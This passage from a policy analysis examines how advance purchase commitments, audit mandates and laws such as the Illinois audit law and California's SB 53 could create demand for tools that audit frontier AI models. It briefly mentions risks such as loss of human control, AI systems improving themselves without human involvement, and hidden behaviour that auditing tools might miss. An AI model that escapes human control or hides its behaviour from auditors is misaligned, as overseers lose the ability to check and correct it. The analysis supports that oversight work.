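A buyer that won't lock up the full price could agree to pay a fee if it leaves. The size of the fee determines whether it only compensates the supplier or keeps the buyer in the contract. Suppose the price is $80 million and the fee is $20 million. Once the tool works, the buyer does better by leaving if it values the tool at less than $60 million. The supplier then gets its development cost back but loses the profit that justified taking a 75% risk of failure. Once a tool has passed its test, the fee must equal the full price to protect the supplier fully.

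Before that point, a cancellation fee equal to the supplier's spending so far is more reasonable. But a supplier that has spent $15 million and privately knows the project is failing would want the buyer to cancel. The contract could address this by lowering the fee if the supplier has missed agreed technical stages.

Having several buyers protects the supplier in another way. Suppose each buyer independently has a 20% chance of failing to pay.

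| | One buyer owes $80 million | Five buyers owe $16 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount received | $64 million | $64 million |
| Chance of receiving the full $80 million | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of receiving at least $40 million | 80% | 94% |
| Chance of receiving nothing | 20% | 0.03% |

Dividing the commitment among five buyers doesn't raise the total payment the supplier can expect on average, so the supplier would want the same price from five buyers as from one. But a bank that had lent the supplier $40 million would much prefer five, provided their obligations were separate, so that one buyer's departure didn't release the rest. If each buyer also guaranteed the others' shares, the expected payment would rise too, but few companies would accept liability for a competitor.

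Having several buyers protects a supplier only if they are unlikely to stop buying at the same time. Five AI laboratories might all cut spending in the same downturn, leaving the supplier no better off than with one buyer. Ben Caldecott, who directs a sustainable finance group at Oxford, made a similar point to Bloomberg about carbon removal, calling its dependence on "a single buyer in a single sector" a serious vulnerability. A commitment backed by a laboratory, a government, a foundation and an insurer would be safer than one backed by four laboratories, even if the laboratories were richer.

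### The proposed AMC bank

Setting all this up for a single tool would be expensive. CGD notes that only a handful of AMCs have followed the vaccine pilot in 17 years, partly because few institutions can run them. Development banks could host more, but many commitments are too small to justify a separate trust fund or fall outside a development bank's mandate. A commitment to buy a tool for auditing AI models would probably have both problems.

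In August CGD proposed a permanent institution, the "AMC bank", to standardise contracts, arrange independent verification, make payments and give long-term promises more credibility. CGD leaves open who should host the bank and admits that it would take time to build. It doesn't think donors need to wait for the bank before funding the commitments CGD has already designed.

A fund set up to buy one tool can reject it unfairly and then close, but a permanent institution such as a bank would have trouble attracting suppliers for its next commitment if it did the same. A permanent institution could also keep specialists in contracts and testing on staff. It would still need separate technical advice for each field, since knowing how to run a vaccine purchase doesn't help anyone design an auditing game.

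A bank might also reduce the amount of idle money, although CGD doesn't propose this. If it had ten commitments of $80 million, each with an independent 25% chance of success, separate escrow accounts would hold $800 million, but payments would average only $200 million. A shared reserve of $480 million could pay for six successes and leave $320 million for other uses. The chance of more than six successes would be less than 1 in 250. But the reserve would be much more likely to fall short if one advance in AI made many of the products possible at once. Suppliers would accept a shared reserve only if a government or a rich foundation promised to cover any shortfall.

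### The objection to locking money up

Many donors will object that AI changes too quickly for an advance purchase commitment. Money promised today for an auditing tool can't go to a better idea next year, or to an emergency. A grantmaker who keeps the money can change plans every few months. If the next few years turn out to be decisive, getting unspent money back in 2030 may be of little use.

A donor who wants companies to spend their own money for several years can't also reserve the right to leave whenever something better appears, because the companies are relying on the donor to stay. Microsoft kept the freedom to pause future purchases and used it, perhaps for good reasons. This hurt developers who had prepared for contracts that never came, and they may now be slower to invest based on any buyer's stated intentions.

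The lost freedom matters less to larger donors. Someone with $10 billion to give could lock up $80 million, less than 1% of the total, and still fund almost anything else. The same commitment would be reckless for a fund with $100 million. Smaller funders could contribute to a shared commitment or stick to grants and prepurchases.

The contract can also let the donor take back money that no supplier is relying on. Suppliers could register with the trustee once they had spent, say, $1 million on a qualifying project. If none had registered after 18 months, the donor could withdraw with six months' notice, unless a supplier registered during the notice period. The donor would then be bound only if the promise was having some effect. A company might spend the minimum just to stop the donor from withdrawing, so the verifier would have to check that registered projects were real and still active.

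## Biofuel mandates, audit laws and voluntary purchases

A donor who hesitates to lock up money for years might instead campaign for a law that would create demand at someone else's expense. In the United States, the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into what they sold. Clancy and colleagues point out that the act covered two kinds of ethanol, with very different results.

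Producers make corn ethanol from starch and cellulosic ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants. In 2007 the corn process was mature, so the industry mainly needed customers, and it met the volumes the law required through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol still needed scientific and engineering advances before producers could make it at commercial scale. Its production fell far short of the required volumes, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly had to lower them.

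The agency had little choice, because it makes no sense to punish a company for not buying a fuel that nobody makes. But a requirement that shrinks when research goes slowly is a poor basis for investing in research. A firm planning a cellulosic plant had to guess how much fuel the law would require when the plant opened, and it earned nothing from the mandate until it had fuel to sell.

A mandate is therefore more reliable for spreading existing products than for creating new ones. One law and two fuels can't prove this in general, and the comparison doesn't show that a purchase commitment would have done better. The pneumococcal commitment also expanded the supply of nearly finished vaccines without any visible effect on research. But a purchase contract can fix the price before the supplier invests and add milestone payments, both of which help when the product is still years away.

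On this evidence, a law could quickly spread the black-box auditing tools that already work, but it would be less likely to produce a white-box tool that outperforms them. AI laws have done neither so far, because none of them requires anyone to buy a tool.

### What the law requires of AI developers

Three American states now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

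California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and reports, including disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier draft required a third-party audit, but legislators dropped that requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

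California lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says that California will need a stronger system of outside evaluation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical and warns that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

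Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess its internal controls, and explain any failings (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer sends the report to the state and publishes a redacted copy.

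The federal framework is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 directs security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides a model crosses the threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to selected partners. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing and the agencies keep the final decision.

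The European Union's AI Act comes closest to mentioning tools. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to try to make them misbehave. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Some specialised high-risk systems also need a formal conformity assessment, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes.

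| Law or framework | Outside testing or audit | What a developer must buy |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Nothing |
| Illinois (audits from January 2028) | Yearly audit of compliance | An auditor's services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Must evaluate the model; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Possibly an evaluator's services |
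| Executive Order 14409 | Government tests, if the developer agrees | Nothing |

An Illinois auditor could probably do most of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff, because the task is to determine whether the company complied with the Act, including its own published framework. That doesn't require searching the model for hidden behaviour. If the framework promises such a search, the auditor might only confirm that the company carried it out.

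The law will still create some demand for tools, since auditors may buy anything that makes their work cheaper or more convincing. But that demand looks too small to fund the development of a new one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Each would have to spend $4.2 million a year on a single auditing tool to cover the $21.1 million yearly subscription calculated earlier. The fine for skipping the whole audit is at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies will probably comply anyway, because of their reputations and the risk of several violations at once, but the fines give them little reason to buy an expensive audit.

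### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would do more for toolmakers than any of these laws. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
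- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor.
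- The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The second and third parts would give outside testers paid work and access to the models, which they mostly lack today, but wouldn't require anyone to buy a tool. Anthropic had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers should have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

A leading company that proposes a law can be accused of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its biggest firms. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. A year later he criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks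 Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Large companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily. Testing that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. A revenue threshold avoids most of this problem. Under the states' threshold of $500 million, the same tests would cost a covered company at most 1% of its revenue.

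Critics on the left worry instead about the AI companies' own role. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's second essay partly addresses these concerns, because he would give decisions to the government and warns against trusting self-regulation as a complete solution.

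It leaves open who would write the tests, which should be a safety-tool supplier's main worry. A laboratory that builds its own interpretability tools could favour a standard that those tools meet. Illinois legislators amended their AI accountability bill partly in response to Anthropic's concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how the bill would protect trade secrets. Those changes may well have improved the bill, and legislators need technical advice, but they could get some of it from people who have no product to sell.

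It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything like Amodei's plan. Democrats take control in January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate. Sacks thinks developers should make sure their technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

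A federal law could even reduce demand for audits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If such a law did not require audits, a supplier that had built a tool for Illinois auditors could lose its market before the first audit. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026), which would leave states free to require more in most areas.

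### How the two kinds of demand compare

| | Audit mandate | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of covered developers times the price of an audit | Whatever the buyers pledge |
| Duration | Until legislators repeal it, weaken it or override it | Until the contract or the money runs out |
| Quality | The least that the regulator accepts | The level in the specification, with more money for better results if the buyer wishes |
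| Who pays | Developers, and through them their customers | Donors, taxpayers or companies that volunteer |
| When the supplier knows the price | After the tool exists | Before it invests |

A mandate is fairer in one respect, because the companies that create the risk pay for checking it. Illinois also charges large developers for administering the Act. With a charity's purchase commitment, a donor pays for something that some of the world's most valuable companies could easily afford.

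The last row matters most for an unfinished tool. Under a mandate, suppliers know that customers will exist but must bargain over the price later, and with only about five customers, each will have considerable power over it. This is the hold-up problem from the first section, and a legal duty to hire an auditor does little to solve it.

Government testing wouldn't remove the need for a separate fund either. The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that its proposed testers would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. A $21.1 million subscription would take at least two fifths of the annual budget after the first year and might exceed it, leaving too little for salaries and computing.

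### Why a mandate may buy the cheapest audit

Suppose two auditors both satisfy the law. One charges $3 million and finds 60% of serious faults, while the other charges $300,000 and finds 10%. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so it saves $2.7 million by hiring the weaker one. It may also have a legal reason to do so. Cooley warns its clients that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and that reports can give regulators a "roadmap" to a company's weaknesses. A toolmaker whose product makes audits more expensive and more revealing will struggle to sell it.

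Some developers will want the better audit. Cooley also lists the benefits of a rigorous audit, such as finding problems before they lead to a lawsuit and winning customers' confidence. How much a developer values the better audit depends largely on who bears the damage from a fault. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of a serious fault that would cause $1 billion of harm, and the developer fixes any fault the auditor finds. The better audit then prevents $25 million of harm on average. The developer gains from paying the extra $2.7 million only if it expects to bear more than about 11% of that harm.

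Liability law can therefore make a mandate work better. Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz agrees. If it did, companies would have more reason to choose a cheap audit, since it would both satisfy the regulator and serve as a defence in court. However, liability gives a company less incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because the damage could be more than the company is worth.

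A legislator could also change what counts as an acceptable audit. An agency could license only auditors who found, say, at least half of the behaviours planted in secret test models, with few false alarms. Licensed auditors would still compete on price, but they could cut costs only by finding faults more efficiently, which would give them a reason to buy good tools. The test would have to improve first, because finding planted behaviours is weak evidence that an auditor can find natural faults.

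So far this argument is based only on incentives. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the quality of the early reports will show whether the worry is justified.

### Whether voluntary buying can last

Carbon removal shows the weakness of relying on voluntary purchases. Microsoft made most of them, and when it paused new purchases, no other buyer filled the gap. *The Carbon Removal Market Can Work*, by the environmental group NRDC, argues that corporate goodwill can start a market but is an unreliable basis for one, because companies make climate commitments partly for publicity and partly because they expect regulation, and both motives can fade quickly. Voluntary purchases of safety tools could decline in the same way if AI regulation became less likely.

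A binding commitment with the money in escrow avoids the sudden stop, but its size is still limited. That is less of a problem for software, because somebody has to pay to invent an auditing tool only once, while carbon removal needs a paying customer for every ton for as long as the world wants carbon removed. A single rich foundation could afford the $80 million promise in the earlier example.

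The tool needs some permanent income. An earlier section assumed that adapting it to a new model costs $400,000. If five developers each release three models a year, the total is $6 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. A one-off fund would eventually run out, but a law could require developers to cover this cost indefinitely. Each developer's share would be well below the $4.2 million it would have to pay towards the original subscription. A purchase commitment could therefore fund the tool's invention, with a mandate covering its upkeep and use.

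Governments can also cut or delay the demand their laws create. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the cellulosic requirement, New York removed its audit clause before the law took effect, and Illinois legislators moved their start date from 2027 to 2028. NRDC notes that the Trump administration has cancelled or stalled many of the carbon-removal demonstrations that Congress funded. A supplier that relies on a law can lose sales after an election, just as one that relies on a company can lose them when that company cuts its budget.

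### Buying first and requiring later

NRDC proposes that governments first help pay for large carbon removal demonstration plants, then buy carbon removal themselves, and finally make polluters pay for it as costs fall and delivery becomes more certain. Voluntary buyers would provide demand until the law does. Frontier already insists on a credible path to legally required demand before it signs a large contract.

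A safety tool could follow a similar path. Buyers would first pay for a tool that passes a demanding test, and auditors would use it on real models for a year or two. A regulator would then revise the buyers' specification based on that experience and adopt it as the legal standard. By then the regulator would know roughly how much an audit with the tool costs and how often the tool raises false alarms.

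Other fields offer partial precedents. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes how the Pentagon worked with a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University to turn its contractors' voluntary cybersecurity agreements into requirements that assessors could check. Under FedRAMP, another federal programme, accredited assessors test cloud services against government standards and officials make the final decision. Both programmes had standards that an assessor could apply, which AI auditing still lacks.

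Adopting the specification might not require a new statute. Illinois already requires auditors to follow "best practices", so a tool that most good auditors used could become part of what the law requires. The European requirement for state-of-the-art tools could work similarly.

The prospect of a law also affects the price a buyer has to promise. Take the supplier that spends $20 million on a tool with a 25% chance of working, and suppose there is a 40% chance that a later law would bring it another $50 million in profit. The table shows three possible contracts and ignores the time between the two payments.

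| Buyer's promise if the tool works | Supplier's total if the law passes | Supplier's total if it doesn't | Buyer's average payment for a working tool | Supplier's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $130 million | $80 million | $80 million | $5 million |
| $60 million | $110 million | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| $80 million, with $50 million repaid if the law passes | $80 million | $80 million | $60 million | $0 |

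The second and third contracts cost the buyer the same on average, but the second puts the legislative risk on the supplier. A start-up has little influence over Congress, so the third is usually better. Under the third, however, the buyer gains $50 million if the law passes. A donor who campaigned for the law could then face the same charge that Sacks made against Anthropic, and should disclose this financial interest and stay out of drafting the standard.

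Timing the requirement is harder. If legislators set a date before any tool works, they risk repeating what happened with cellulosic ethanol. They could instead have the requirement take effect a year after an independent verifier has approved tools from two suppliers. But developers could then postpone it by refusing to let suppliers test tools on their models. The law would therefore need to require developers to give suppliers access from the start, before they had to use any tool.

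Waiting for two suppliers also prevents the law from creating a monopoly. If only one tool qualified, its owner could charge developers almost any price, because they would have no lawful alternative. A buyer who has paid for the invention can guard against this by fixing the later licence fee in the original contract.

A law would also need tools to have its full effect. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. If the centre could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers released 20 models, eight would be released without a completed evaluation. A tool that cut the time for each evaluation by 40% would let the same staff evaluate all 20.

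### The risk of locking in a weak tool

Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Entrenching ineffective rules is a serious danger for auditing tools, because a tool can pass today's tests without being much help with real faults.

Suppose a regulator in 2028 requires a tool that raises an auditor's success rate by 15 percentage points, and in 2030 a new firm offers one that raises it by 40. Developers that already own the approved tool have no legal reason to buy the better one. Auditors have trained on the old tool, and its supplier can spend part of its guaranteed income on lobbying to keep the standard. The old tool may also be becoming less effective, if developers have learned to train models that pass it. A voluntary buyer could also choose badly, but would be committed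 to the tool only until the contract ended.

NRDC says Microsoft's dominance made it a "de facto standard setter" for carbon removal. The first large buyer of safety tools might have the same influence, even without a law, if other buyers and regulators copied its specification to avoid writing their own. That buyer should therefore publish the evidence behind each requirement, including the requirements it is least sure of, so that regulators don't mistake a provisional figure for a settled one.

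Legislators can reduce the risk by putting only the lasting duties in the statute, such as access for auditors and publication of their findings. An agency could set the technical standard in rules that expire after two or three years unless it renews them based on new evidence. Like the purchase contract, those rules should specify results rather than methods.

The purchase fund could also continue after the law takes effect. The law could require the minimum levels in the target product profile, while the fund paid a bonus for tools that reached the preferred levels. Once two suppliers had sustained the preferred levels for a couple of years, the agency could make those levels the new minimum. The firm with the better tool in 2030 would then have a customer immediately and might later have a market created by the law.

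Waiting still has drawbacks despite these safeguards, because even a weak audit gives outsiders some access and produces evidence about what audits miss. Singer and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to California's disclosure law. Illinois has in effect chosen to begin audits while the tools are still being developed. If a commitment were signed early in 2027 with a firm that already has a working method, the firm might deliver a tool in about 18 months, probably too late for most of the first round of Illinois audits in 2028 but in time for the second.
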